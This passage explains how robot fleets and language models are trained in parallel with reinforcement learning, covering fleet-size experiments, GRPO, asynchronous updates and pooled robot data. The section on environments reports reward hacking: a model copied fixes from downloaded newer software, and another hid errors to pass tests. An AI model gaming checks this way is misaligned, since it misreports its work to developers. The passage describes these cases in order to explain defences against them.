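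Their learner spreads the information backwards with a form of Q-learning. A critic network estimates how likely each chunk is to lead to success, based largely on the value of the situation that follows. If the robot usually succeeds once the lid is on the teapot, putting on the lid gets a high estimate, and after further training so do the steps that led up to it.

The hard part is estimating the value of the next situation. Ordinary Q-learning uses the highest estimated value among all possible actions, but a robot arm can make endless movements that nobody has tried, and the critic's estimates for those are guesses. Averaging over the stored actions is safer, but it understates the value of rare successes. Suppose the store holds ten chunks from one situation, seven with an estimated value of 0.2 and three with 0.9. The average is 0.41, even though the robot could choose a chunk valued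 at 0.9.

A second network therefore learns the whole spread of values, and the learner uses a point high in that spread. In the example, the 90 per cent point is 0.9, meaning that at least 90 per cent of the chunks have values no higher than 0.9, so the situation counts as worth 0.9. The 60 per cent point is only 0.2. During live practice, the learner starts from the 90 per cent point and moves down when the spread is wide, which makes it more cautious where the estimates are less certain. It then adjusts the policy towards movements that the critic rates more highly.

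On the four long tasks, the final score was 0.91 when Wang and colleagues used a spread of values for each situation and 0.78 when they used a single number. On the grocery tasks, where nearly everything worked, the scores were almost equal at 0.99 and 0.97.

Over all eight tasks, the policy averaged 95 per cent after four hours of live practice, or about 60 robot-hours. The same method reached 88 per cent from stored data alone. Imitating demonstrations gave 76 per cent, and RECAP and HG-DAgger each gave 85. The group used its own versions of those two methods, so the comparison doesn't test π*0.6 itself. The stored data came to 652 hours, including 188 hours of people deliberately exploring ways to fail. Live practice added less than a tenth to that data and closed more than half of the gap between 88 and 100 per cent.

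The 95 per cent figure combines two measures. For the grocery tasks, it counts completed attempts. For the long tasks, judges gave each step 1 point, or half a point if it was imperfect or needed a second try, and averaged the points. In a task with six steps, a score of 0.91 means that the robot loses about half a point per attempt. That could mean one small slip in nearly every attempt or complete failure in one attempt out of eleven, a difference that would matter a lot to a customer.

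Wang and colleagues' study is good evidence that a fleet can improve one policy for many tasks at once. However, they kept the fleet at 16 robots throughout, so the study doesn't show how much each additional robot contributed.

### Letting failures choose which successes to copy

Yu and colleagues varied the size of the fleet and also tried to do without corrections. For each of five tasks, they first trained a policy with demonstrations and HG-DAgger. The robots then practised without anyone taking control. People marked each episode as a success or a failure and reset the scene, and the policy learned by imitating the fleet's successful episodes.

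Imitating one's own successes is a simple form of reinforcement learning. The policy gradient weights each action by the reward that followed. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, failed episodes contribute nothing, so the gradient is the same as for imitating the successful ones.

But a robot that packs a phone successfully does most of it in ways it had already mastered, and copying those parts again teaches it little. Yu and colleagues show this with a model of a task in several stages. Stage k fails with probability φₖ, so the chance of completing the task is

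J = (1 − φ₁) × (1 − φ₂) × (1 − φ₃) × …

Each stage has one adjustable parameter. Copying a successful attempt at stage k shifts that parameter in proportion to φₖ, because a stage that nearly always works needs little correction. Each unit of shift raises J in proportion to J × φₖ, so the total benefit is proportional to J × φₖ². One successful example of a stage that fails 20 per cent of the time is therefore worth 100 successful examples of a stage that fails 2 per cent of the time.

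The learner should therefore concentrate on the stages where robots fail, but a label of "failure" for the whole episode doesn't identify the stage. Yu and colleagues find it by searching for similar moments in successful episodes:

1. When an episode fails, the program takes up to three seconds of it, ending a third of a second before the recorded end.
2. It turns each frame into a list of numbers that describe the camera images and the positions of the joints.
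3. In every stored success, it looks for the stretch that most resembles those three seconds. The frames must match in order, but the successful robot may take up to twice as long.
4. It keeps the ten best matches and adds a second before and after each one.
5. It makes the learner more likely to train on the actions in those stretches.

If a robot topples the lid while closing a phone box, for example, the program finds ten occasions when robots in the fleet got the lid on from much the same position. It trains the policy to imitate those successes, never the failed movements. Most of the benefit of sharing comes from this step, since a robot that keeps dropping the lid may have no successes of its own to learn from.

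The extra weight fades unless the failure recurs. A new chunk starts with a weight of 0.5. After each search, the program multiplies all weights by 0.88, then adds as much as 1 to the weight of each chunk it has just found. A new chunk that matches fully rises to 1.44, while one that doesn't match falls to 0.44, so the matched chunk is about three times as likely to come up in training. If the matched chunk is never matched again, its weight halves over the next five or six searches.

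Yu and colleagues tested these choices on phone packing with 16 robots. The policy started at 79.2 per cent, and the full method raised it to 86.7 per cent. When the learner drew on all successes equally, the policy fell to 64.2 per cent, so plain imitation of the fleet's successes made it worse. When the full method left out the extra second on each side of a match, the policy fell to 57.5 per cent.

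How often the robots received a new policy also mattered. Of the three intervals tested, 500 updates worked best. At 1,500, the success rate fell to 80.0 per cent, presumably because the robots spent longer repeating mistakes that the learner had already corrected. At 100, it fell to 75.0 per cent, and Yu and colleagues suggest that too little experience accumulated under each policy. If a run used all 10,000 updates in the training schedule, the robots got about 20 new policies in a working day, far fewer than OpenAI Five went through.

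Small changes affect these results a lot. For instance, lowering the 0.88 to 0.8 reduced the result by 16 points. Each result seems to come from one training run, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### From two robots to 96

Yu and colleagues tested every policy on two robots that had supplied no training data, with 60 attempts on each. The table gives the success rate for each task before and after practice, by the number of robots that practised.

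| Task | Before | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Putting flowers in a vase | 98.3 | – | 96.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 | – | – | – |
| Folding a T-shirt | 85.8 | – | 83.3 | 94.2 | 98.3 | – | – | – |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 60.0 | 40.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 97.5 | – | – | – |
| Assembling a stool | 81.7 | – | – | 75.0 | 92.5 | 93.3 | – | – |
| Packing a phone | 79.2 | – | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

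On all five tasks, the smallest fleet made the policy worse. The drops for flowers and T-shirts are small enough to be chance, but four robots cut the success rate for phone packing by 28 points, and eight cut it by 8. Yu and colleagues think that a small fleet produces too few different successes to match the ways the policy fails. The learner probably also trains on the same few episodes too many times, which harmed OpenAI Five as well. Fleets of 16 or more improved the policy in every test.

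Beyond that size, adding robots kept improving phone packing. Out of 120 attempts, the policy failed 16 times after practice by 16 robots, 9 times after 32, 6 after 64 and 2 after 96. Each doubling of the fleet cut failures by a third to a half. The overall drop from 16 failures to 2 is unlikely to be chance, though the last drop, from 6 to 2, could easily be.

Cutting the failure rate from 5 per cent to under 2 leaves less than half as many failures for someone to deal with, even though the gains seem to be running out when measured in percentage points.

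HG-DAgger had gained less from larger fleets on the three hardest tasks. The last column shows what happened when Yu and colleagues combined the data from the separate runs:

| Task | Demonstrations only | 1 robot | 4 robots | 8 robots | 16 robots | Combined data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plugging in a phone charger | 15.8 | 0.8 | 59.2 | 59.2 | – | 60.0 |
| Assembling a stool | 63.3 | 1.7 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 63.3 | 81.7 |
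| Packing a phone | 1.7 | 1.7 | 32.5 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 79.2 |

Going from eight robots to 16 barely improved phone packing and lowered the score on the stool task by 17 points. Yu and colleagues suggest that people can't properly watch and correct so many robots, though they also mention changes in the data as a possible cause. Steering the robots remotely is difficult in any case. Six people who packed phones this way succeeded 75 per cent of the time on average, and the least successful only 25 per cent. A policy that imitates such corrections will therefore learn some poor technique.

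There are reasons to doubt that human correction has a hard limit, though. Combining the data from the separate runs raised phone packing from 67.5 to 79.2 per cent, so more corrections still helped on that task. The two methods also started from different policies, and nobody tested HG-DAgger with more than 16 robots.

The one-robot results support the idea that training on several robots makes a policy less dependent on any one machine. When Yu and colleagues tested the policy on other robots of the same model, training on a single robot reduced the success rate for stool assembly from 63.3 to 1.7 per cent.

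### Waiting for the slowest robot

A fleet can learn *synchronously*, where every robot finishes an episode before the next update, or *asynchronously*, where each robot works at its own pace. Synchronous learning keeps the data fresh, but faster robots have to wait for the slowest one.

Yu and colleagues estimated the effect of making robots wait for one another, using the records of a 96-robot run that lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour for lunch. Working asynchronously, the robots completed 9,834 episodes. The group used each robot's actual sequence of episodes and pauses to calculate that only 33 per cent of those episodes would have fitted into the day if every update had waited for all the robots. A typical robot was ready for a new episode every 4.1 minutes, but a typical synchronised round would have taken 9.3 minutes.

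This affects large fleets more than small ones. If each robot has a 2 per cent chance of a long delay in any round, a fleet of four completes 92 per cent of its rounds without a long delay, but a fleet of 96 completes only 14 per cent.

Faults explain little of the loss. When Yu and colleagues replaced every pause involving a fault with one of normal length, the synchronous fleet still completed only 42 per cent of the episodes. When they set all pauses to normal length, it completed 78 per cent. The worst delays therefore came from ordinary pauses that ran long, such as slow resets. The remaining 22 per cent shortfall came from differences in the lengths of episodes and typical pauses.

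The comparison counts episodes, and fresher data might have made each episode in the synchronous version more useful. It also assumes that the synchronous version waits for all 96 robots, though updating once 80 had finished could avoid most of the delay. Still, OpenAI found that waiting slowed training by a similar amount in Dota. Stale data needs less correction here than in IMPALA, because imitating a successful movement still makes sense when a slightly older policy produced it.

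Faults matter more if they stop the whole fleet. During the run, a fault such as a lost network connection or a drained battery occurred every 22 minutes on average. The system restarted only the affected robots, so faults took up 1.3 per cent of robot time. If every fault had forced a ten-minute restart of all 96 robots, the fleet would have worked for 22 minutes out of every 32, or 69 per cent of the time. With 1,024 equally reliable robots, faults would come every two minutes, and the fleet would work for about 17 per cent of the time.

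### What the larger fleet gained

Every robot in a given task practised for the same length of time, about seven or eight hours per run, so the 96 robots had six times as much experience as the 16. The comparison shows how much better a policy gets when a larger fleet practises for a day. It doesn't show how much faster the larger fleet learns, because Yu and colleagues don't report how soon each fleet reached a given success rate. The 96 robots may have passed 86.7 per cent, the final result for 16 robots, early in the run or near its end.

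The missing experiment is to let 16 robots practise for six days. They would gather the same 660 robot-hours, according to the formula for physical practice. They might learn less, because 16 robots differ from one another less than 96 do, or more, because the policy could improve six times as often between attempts. A large fleet would have a benefit beyond saving days only if the 16 robots learned less.

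Where people are available to help, some of their attention can replace a great deal of robot time. Yu and colleagues trained a single robot to pack phones with RLT, a reinforcement learning method that makes small adjustments to a fixed policy. The robot reached 85.0 per cent after only about 40 practice episodes, with a person in control for some 40 per cent of the time. The 16-robot fleet reached 86.7 per cent with no corrections, but took about 1,600 episodes, estimated from the pace of the large run. The larger fleets were clearly better than RLT, and so was the 16-robot fleet at plugging in a charger, where it reached 97.5 per cent against RLT's 75.8.

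Each of Yu's policies also handles only one task. Testing on two unused robots is a good safeguard against a policy that works only on the machines used in training, but those two robots were the same model as the rest. The study does not show whether the gains would hold for a robot that must do hundreds of jobs, or for a fleet of different robot models.

AgiBot took part in all three studies, which is another reason for some caution, because it sells robots and benefits from evidence that buying more of them makes each one better. Yu's group, which also included researchers from Tsinghua University and the company Infinigence AI, published the number of successes on each test robot and the results for fleets that made the policy worse. The main gap is that no one without a stake in the result has repeated the experiment.

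The biggest practical limit is the work that people still had to do. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots (68 per cent) were moving at any moment, far higher than the 4 to 27 per cent for Google's QT-Opt arms. Faults account for only about one of the other 31, so most were probably waiting for someone to judge the attempt and reset the scene. The fleet finished an attempt every 2.5 seconds. If judging and resetting each one took a person 30 seconds, the work would have kept 12 people busy without a break, and a fleet of 1,000 robots would need about 125 people.

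## Language models trained in many environments at once

Every attempt by the 96 robots needed a person to judge it and reset the scene. A language model can practise on tasks where software does both jobs, so a company can run thousands of attempts at once and train one set of parameters on all the results.

A language model writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and its policy gives a probability for every possible next token. The model acts by writing commands. A program called the *harness* carries out each command and adds the result to the text the model reads. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, defines a practice task as a problem, an environment and a verification system. For a coding task, these might be a bug report, a copy of the faulty software, and tests that the repaired software must pass.

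### One update from eight attempts

Many developers use *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), in which several copies attempt the same task and the learner compares their results. Suppose eight copies try to fix a bug and four succeed. With a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing, the average reward is 0.5. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus this average, which is 0.5 for a success and −0.5 for a failure. The learner makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely.

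Say the model starts either by reproducing the bug or by editing the code straight away, each with a probability of 50 per cent. Four copies start each way. Three of the four that reproduced the bug succeed, but only one of the four that went straight to editing does. Write the probability of reproducing the bug first as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a parameter that now stands at 0. As z rises, the logarithm of that probability rises at a rate of 0.5, and the logarithm of the probability of editing first falls at the same rate. The policy gradient multiplies each attempt's rate by its advantage and averages the results. The three successes that reproduced the bug and the three failures that didn't each contribute +0.25, while the other two attempts each contribute −0.25:

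(6 × 0.25 − 2 × 0.25) / 8 = 0.125

With this added to z, the probability of reproducing the bug first rises from 50 to 53 per cent. Real training changes billions of parameters at once, in much smaller steps. Every copy then gets the new parameters, including copies that were working on other tasks.

If all eight attempts succeed or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. For a task that the model solves 1 per cent of the time, every attempt fails in 92 per cent of groups of eight and 85 per cent of groups of 16. Learners usually drop these groups.

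*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes some of the largest published training runs of this kind. Each update used 1,568 tasks with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. The average attempt was 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long, about the length of a novel. Xiaomi used thousands of GPUs and spent $2.6 million on this stage of training for the larger of its two models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Generating the attempts accounted for 44 per cent of the cost, updating the parameters for another 44 per cent, and grading the attempts for the remaining 12 per cent.

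### Where the environments come from

*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the number of tasks of each kind:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searching the web | 50,275 | Real search tools |
| Fixing software | 24,667 | Real software projects |
| Solving maths, logic and data problems by running code | 5,908 | Real coding tool |
| General tasks, such as planning a trip | 4,417 | 1,827 synthetic environments |

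DeepSeek used its own model to build the synthetic environments. For trip planning, the model collected data on hotels, restaurants and attractions, stored them in a database, and wrote functions to search it. It then wrote a simple task, a solution, and a program to check solutions. If its solution failed the check, it revised the solution or the program, and then it made the task harder step by step. In one example, the traveller wants three days in different cities, and the limit on restaurant spending depends on the price of the hotel. A plan that meets every condition is hard to find but easy to check. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, because the others would have given the learner no successes to learn from.

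Xiaomi's mix was 68 per cent coding, 13 per cent visual design, 12 per cent general tool use, 4 per cent cybersecurity and 3 per cent following long contexts. Its coding tasks came from public software projects, employee requests, detailed specifications and existing code that a model had to recreate. For office work, Xiaomi's agents built thousands of environments with local imitations of commercial software, which a program can reset to the same state before each attempt. DeepSeek's newer recipe also rebuilds situations where its model failed, so the model can practise them again.

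Errors in these environments can do a lot of damage, because shared learning spreads bad habits as efficiently as good ones. One such habit is *reward hacking*, which means earning the reward without doing the task. Xiaomi's model, for example, sometimes downloaded a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair and copied the fix. Running many copies helps find rare successes, but it also helps find rare tricks like this. A trick found in one attempt in 10,000 will appear in 92 per cent of updates with 25,000 attempts each. If training rewards only test results, it will reinforce the trick as a success unless something catches it.

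Xiaomi removed leftover files that revealed solutions, blocked network access, and had another agent search for loopholes until it found no more. During training, the company gave zero reward to attempts with confirmed cheating. These stayed below 2 per cent of all attempts, though that figure excludes any cheating the checks missed. People don't have to reset these environments, but making them trustworthy still takes a good deal of work.

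### Practice that carries over to new tasks

DeepSeek tested whether training in synthetic environments improves a model's performance in other environments. It took a model that had been trained only to imitate examples and applied reinforcement learning on the synthetic tasks alone. The model's scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use whose environments it had never encountered. Another version, trained by reinforcement learning only on search and coding, didn't improve on those tests.

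This shows that practice can carry over to new environments, but it doesn't show that 1,827 environments are better than 200. DeepSeek changed the kind of task as well as the number of environments. The synthetic tasks also resemble the three tests more closely than coding does, since the synthetic tasks and the tests all require the model to combine unfamiliar functions. An experiment with the same number of attempts spread over 20, 200 and 2,000 environments would be a much better test of whether more environments help.

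Xiaomi varied the harness, training a model with four simple ones and testing it with three others, including those in the commercial coding tools Codex and Claude Code. On DeepSWE, a test of long software tasks, the model's average success rate with the unfamiliar harnesses rose from about 50 to 66 per cent. A smaller model with 9 billion parameters also improved on every combination of coding test and harness. On Xiaomi's own coding test, it gained an average of 7.4 percentage points with the four harnesses it had practised on and roughly half as much, 3.9 points, with the other three.

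Xiaomi doesn't report how a model trained with one harness does on the three unfamiliar ones, so some or all of the 3.9 points might have come from practising coding in any harness.

### Updating before every attempt has finished

Attempts vary even more in length than the robots' episodes did. Xiaomi drew its tasks from 25 sources, and the average attempt took 66 times as long for the slowest source as for the fastest.

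Developers therefore train asynchronously, as the 96-robot fleet did, instead of making every GPU wait for the slowest attempt. *Relax* (2026), which describes one such asynchronous system, reports that an earlier one, AReaL (2025), sped up training by as much as 2.77 times. In Xiaomi's version, the learner interrupts unfinished attempts once it has enough finished ones, then resumes them with the new policy, so the beginning and end of an attempt can come from different policies. The learner corrects for this with weights like IMPALA's, and ignores any token whose probabilities under the two policies differ by more than a set factor, initially five.

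A small amount of staleness seems to do little harm. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) tried limits of four and eight updates on how far the learner could get ahead of the copies, and the two limits worked equally well. Xiaomi used a limit of four.

*DORA* (2026) found that fresh attempts succeeded 58.9 per cent of the time and attempts one update old 55.6 per cent. But harder problems lead to longer answers, which are more likely to be unfinished when the parameters change. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap shrank to less than 0.6 percentage points. This shows that slightly stale attempts succeed about as often as fresh ones, but it is weaker evidence that the model learns as much from them, which depends on how far the policy has moved since they were generated.

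*Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that updates become fragile as staleness grows, which can destabilise the later part of a run and leave the model worse. Its remedy limits how far the stalest tokens can move the policy. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) distinguishes staleness that builds up while a copy is writing an attempt from staleness that builds up while the finished attempt waits for the learner. On maths problems, discarding the attempts with the most harmful staleness gave better results than using everything, and kept most of the time saved. DeepSeek drops stale attempts only if they failed, because a model gains little from learning to avoid mistakes it would no longer make.

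Copies with identical parameters can also compute different probabilities, because the software that generates text rounds numbers differently from the software that trains the model. The South Korean essay on Hinton's argument raised a similar objection. Here the difference affects training, because the learner divides a probability from one program by a probability from the other, and rounding errors distort the resulting weights. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise arithmetic in the last layer in both programs, the success rate their model was approaching rose from 52 to 61 per cent.

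### Which choices raise the ceiling

That figure of 61 per cent comes from a curve that Khatri and colleagues fitted to each training run:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the success rate after an amount of computing C, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling that the model approaches but never reaches. M is the amount of computing at which the model has made half its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply it improves. B was 1.7 in the longest training run. At that value, the model has made 76 per cent of its gain after twice M, 91 per cent after four times M and 98 per cent after ten times M.

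They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had set aside. In the longest run, which used 100,000 GPU-hours and 7,400 updates, a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. The ceiling was a success rate of 64.5 per cent. This and their other experiments led to a recipe called ScaleRL, and to estimates of what each choice affects:

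| Change | Effect on the ceiling | Effect on speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Larger model | Higher | Passed the smaller model with a sixth of its computing |
| Longer attempts, up to 32,000 tokens | Higher | Slower at first |
| More attempts per update | Higher | Slower at first |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | Higher in a basic recipe, similar in ScaleRL | Slightly faster in ScaleRL |
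| Newer rule for weighting stale tokens | Higher in a basic recipe, similar in ScaleRL | Faster |
| Generating attempts continuously, not in alternation with updates | Similar or slightly higher | Much faster |
| Different ways of averaging and scaling the rewards | Little change | Small gains |

The two rows with mixed results reflect conflicting findings from two sets of experiments. Several improvements raised the ceiling when Khatri and colleagues added them individually to a basic recipe. But removing any one improvement from the full recipe changed the ceiling by at most 2 percentage points, which is no more than the variation between repeated runs. The improvements probably fix overlapping problems, so each matters less when the others are present. The removal tests didn't cover model size, attempt length or the number of attempts per update, so the evidence that these raise the ceiling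 is less contradictory.

According to the theory of critical batch size, a larger batch reduces the number of updates needed but leads to the same final performance. But Khatri and colleagues found that runs with more attempts per update improved more slowly at first and reached higher final performance. With small batches, the model kept improving on problems like those it had practised but stopped improving on other maths tests. This is the most important result for parallel training, because it suggests that extra copies may raise a language model's final performance as well as speed up its training. A speed-up figure doesn't measure that improvement in final performance.

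How the copies divided their work seemed to matter much less. With the total number of attempts held constant, giving each problem 8, 16, 24 or 32 attempts made almost no difference. But the problems all came from one collection of maths questions, so this result is weak evidence about a mixture as varied as Xiaomi's.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026) tested these curves again and reports that the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, beyond the point where most runs stop. Until then, a simpler formula in which each doubling of computing brings the same gain also fits well. Predictions for twice the computing were reliable in maths but varied more in coding and planning. A ceiling estimated early in a run is therefore much less certain than one the run has almost reached, especially for the long tasks that companies now care most about.

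### Separate models that exchange their attempts

The systems described so far train one model in one data centre. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) presents SAPO (swarm sampling policy optimization), a method for training separate models that send each other their attempts as ordinary text. Each model keeps its own parameters, and the models don't need to be the same size or run on similar hardware. Text is also easy to send over a home internet connection.

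In the main experiment, eight copies of a small model with half a billion parameters solved puzzles in logic, arithmetic and other subjects for 2,000 rounds. In each round, every model trained on eight questions with eight answers to each. Without sharing, a model answered all eight questions itself. With sharing, it answered fewer and borrowed the rest, complete with the other models' answers. Amico and colleagues added up all the rewards that the eight models earned during training:

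| Own questions | Borrowed questions | Total reward | Gain over no sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 0 | 562 | – |
| 6 | 2 | 854 | 52% |
| 4 | 4 | 1,093 | 94% |
| 2 | 6 | 946 | 68% |

An equal mix did best. It also halved the number of answers each model had to write, so the higher reward didn't come from more attempts.

When the models borrowed six questions out of eight, their performance swung up and down as they repeatedly learned and forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that good models picked up bad answers from weaker ones, and that the common pool got worse because each model contributed less to it. In each round, the other seven models added only 14 questions in total. If half of those were too easy or too hard to be useful, a model had to choose six from the remaining seven, so the models trained on nearly the same material. Another cause may be that each model treats borrowed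 answers as its own, even those it would have been very unlikely to write. IMPALA's weights would have reduced the influence of those unlikely answers.

The 94 per cent gain probably overstates the benefit of sharing. Models that borrowed could skip questions whose eight answers had all earned the same reward, while models that worked alone could not. Khatri and colleagues found that dropping such questions helps even when nothing is shared. The gain is also measured in total reward over the whole of training, so a model that learned quickly would have a much higher total than a slower one even if both ended at the same level. Some of the early learning may have been as simple as picking up the answer format required by the checking program, which Amico and colleagues noticed spread through the group almost immediately.

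Amico and colleagues also ran a public demonstration in which thousands of volunteers trained models on their own computers. The half-billion-parameter model again learned more in the group than alone, and the difference became statistically clear after about 175 rounds. A newer and more capable model with 0.6 billion parameters gained nothing. Amico and colleagues think this may be because the volunteers' models borrowed from each other at random, without skipping useless questions. A more capable model may also have less to learn from the others. Amico and colleagues work for Gensyn, the company that runs the network. They didn't compare their eight separate models with the obvious alternative of one shared model trained on all eight models' attempts.

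### When one attempt takes 16 hours

On 80 GPUs, the longest run by Khatri and colleagues would have taken 52 days, or about ten minutes per update. If a company instead trains a model on tasks that each take the model 16 hours, and the policy needs 1,000 successive updates, each based on the results of the one before, training takes 16,000 hours, or about 1.8 years, however many copies run. This is the same serial floor as in the slot machine problem, with rounds of 16 hours.

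The 16 hours must be how long the task takes the model. A programming job that takes a person two days may take a model much less time, because the model reads and types faster. The floor is hardest to avoid when the model has to wait for something it can't speed up, such as a long computation, a laboratory test or a reply from a customer.

The number of revisions matters just as much, and it varies enormously:

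| Training run | Successive updates | Time if each update took 16 hours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Five | About 7 million | About 12,800 years |
| ScaleRL, longest run | 7,400 | 13.5 years |
| MiMo-V2.6 | About 30 | 20 days |

The 30 updates come from Xiaomi's published timeline of interruptions, which appears to cover all of training. The update counts aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI Five started from nothing, while Xiaomi's model could already do much of what it was practising. But they show that a developer can make far fewer updates by using many more attempts for each one. Xiaomi used about 33 times as many attempts per update as Khatri and colleagues did in most of their experiments. It also changed the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes, because larger batches helped less and less under the old rule. According to *MiMo-V2.6*, the new rule uses data more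 efficiently beyond the critical batch size.

Tolerating staleness also reduces the minimum training time. If the learner can use attempts that began up to eight updates ago, it can make eight updates in the time one attempt takes, so a thousand updates take 2,000 hours, or 83 days. With Xiaomi's limit of four, they take 167 days. These figures assume that using older data doesn't increase the number of updates needed. Khatri and colleagues tested a lag of eight on maths answers of up to about 14,000 tokens, and it may not work as well for tasks ten times as long. OpenAI Five learned noticeably more slowly when its data lagged eight versions behind, though each version contained 32 updates.

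Partial credit can give the learner feedback before an attempt ends. If a 16-hour task has a test that the model can pass after two hours, the learner can start using that result 14 hours early. Even a score given at the end can reduce the number of updates needed, because it distinguishes attempts that nearly worked from attempts that achieved nothing. Xiaomi's office tasks use checklists to give partial credit, with separate items for, say, the right figures in a database and the right format for a report. However, a model may learn to collect the easy points and neglect the rest of the job.

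The developer can also use shorter tasks for most of the practice. If 900 of the 1,000 updates use one-hour tasks and only the last 100 use 16-hour tasks, training takes 2,500 hours, or 104 days. Short tasks can also come from long ones. In a later stage of training, Xiaomi saved the history of long attempts and had the model write only the next turn from many points in them, while a specialised teacher model scored every token. The model could then practise the later hours of a task without repeating the earlier ones. This is possible because software can save and restore the state of a task. However, some skills, such as noticing on the second day that the first day's plan was wrong, may develop only in complete attempts.

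The 1.8-year figure therefore illustrates a real constraint, but it is a poor forecast for software tasks. It would be more accurate for work in which nobody can save the state of the world, score progress early, or find a shorter exercise that teaches the same thing.

### How much one attempt teaches

A common-sense objection to this kind of training is that it yields very little information for the work involved. An attempt of 130,000 tokens ends in a pass or a fail, which provides at most one bit. If the model passes only 1 per cent of the time, the average is 0.08 bits per attempt, because nearly every result is a failure that could have been predicted. By this measure, one of Xiaomi's updates extracts at most 25,000 bits from about 3 billion tokens. If every reward had been a pass or a fail, 30 updates would have provided at most about 94 kilobytes, which is less than a typical photograph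 takes up.

GRPO also gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt gets as much reinforcement as the step that solved the problem. If a bad habit lowers the chance of success from 60 to 50 per cent, then by the slot machine rule, detecting the difference takes about 200 attempts with the habit and 200 without it. Sixteen attempts at one task are too few, but the same habit may appear in thousands of attempts at other tasks, and their gradients add up. This is a good reason to train on many tasks at once, provided the habit has similar effects in all of them.

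Yet the method does improve models. On DeepSWE, MiMo-V2.6-Pro rose from 58.4 to 72.6 per cent during reinforcement learning, and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash from 48.7 to 65.7. In Xiaomi's comparison, the finished Pro model scored 71.9, close to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 74.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 73.0. DeepSeek reports that its models kept improving as it spent more on reinforcement learning, which by late 2025 cost more than a tenth as much as the initial training on text.

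A small amount of information can improve the model this much because the model already knows a great deal. Choosing the best of a thousand approaches takes only ten bits if the model can already carry out all of them. Xiaomi's previous Pro model scored 19.0 on DeepSWE, so about three-quarters of the improvement came before this stage of reinforcement learning, from changes that included training on many recordings of agents at work. Reinforcement learning then made the model choose its better approaches more reliably. DeepSeek's rule of discarding tasks that its model never solved in 100 attempts fits this explanation, because those tasks give the model no successful attempts to learn from.

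Developers can also spend more on grading so that the model learns more from each attempt. In most of Xiaomi's coding tasks, another model compares all the attempts at a task and ranks the successful ones by quality. The learner then shifts some of the advantage from the worse successes to the better ones. If four of eight attempts pass, each of the four starts with an advantage of 0.5. Suppose the grader gives two of them a quality factor of 1 and the other two 0.5. After rescaling to keep the total advantage the same, the better two have an advantage of 0.67 each and the other two have 0.33 each.

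Xiaomi compared coding runs with and without the grader, using the smaller model. Without the grader, attempts grew longer until many hit the length limit, and the success rate became hard to improve. The model also learned to pass tests with clumsy workarounds, such as hiding errors. With the grader, the success rate was still rising after 52 updates. The grader is less reliable than a test, but it can distinguish a careful repair from one that passes by luck.

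Training can therefore produce large gains, although the objection is right that each attempt yields little. The low yield is manageable when attempts run on GPUs and the developer can start 25,000 of them together. If each attempt took a physical machine 16 hours, 10,000 machines would have to run nonstop for 40 hours to supply a single update.

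## Pooling what different robots and separately trained models have learned

The agents described so far were mostly copies of one system, or at least had the same body. But it is hard to find 10,000 identical machines to train, because laboratories own different robots, companies train different models, and every phone holds a different person's data. Learners that differ can still gain a lot from pooling what they have learned, but some can get worse.

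### One model for 22 kinds of robot

In *Open X-Embodiment*, O'Neill, Rehman and colleagues (2023) combined 60 existing datasets from 34 laboratories into a collection of more than a million episodes from 22 types of robot. They trained models on the data from nine types of robot arm, including the RT-1 and QT-Opt recordings, to test whether data from other robots improve a model's control of any one robot.

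O'Neill and colleagues put the recordings into a common format. The model receives images from one camera and a written instruction, and outputs seven numbers: three for the position of the robot's hand, three for its orientation and one for the gripper. They standardized little else. The numbers stand for positions on some robots and speeds on others, and the directions of the axes also vary. The same seven numbers can therefore produce very different movements, so the model has to infer from the images which robot it is controlling.

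One of their two networks, RT-1-X, has the same 35-million-parameter design as RT-1. The other, RT-2-X, has 55 billion parameters and had already learned from images and text on the web.

Pooling clearly helped robots with little data of their own. On four of five small datasets, RT-1-X did better than the method the dataset's owners had developed for it. Across all five, RT-1-X's average success rate was about one and a half times that of the same network trained on each robot's data alone.

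The results were different for two large datasets, one of which was tested in two laboratories:

| Robot | Small network, own data | Small network, pooled data | Large network, pooled data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WidowX arm, at Stanford | 40% | 27% | 50% |
| WidowX arm, at Berkeley | 30% | 27% | 30% |
| Google's kitchen robot | 92% | 73% | 91% |

With the small network, pooling more than tripled the kitchen robot's failures, from 8 to 27 per cent. This is called *negative transfer*, when learning from other agents' tasks or bodies makes an agent worse at its own. O'Neill and colleagues attribute it to the network having too few parameters to fit such a varied mixture of data. A network that can't distinguish between the robots will sometimes output a movement suited to a different one. A robot with thousands of good recordings can lose more performance this way than one with very few.

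The large network mostly avoided the problem. But the table has no results for a large network trained on one robot's data alone, so the improvement from 40 to 50 per cent at Stanford may come from the network's size and its knowledge of the web.

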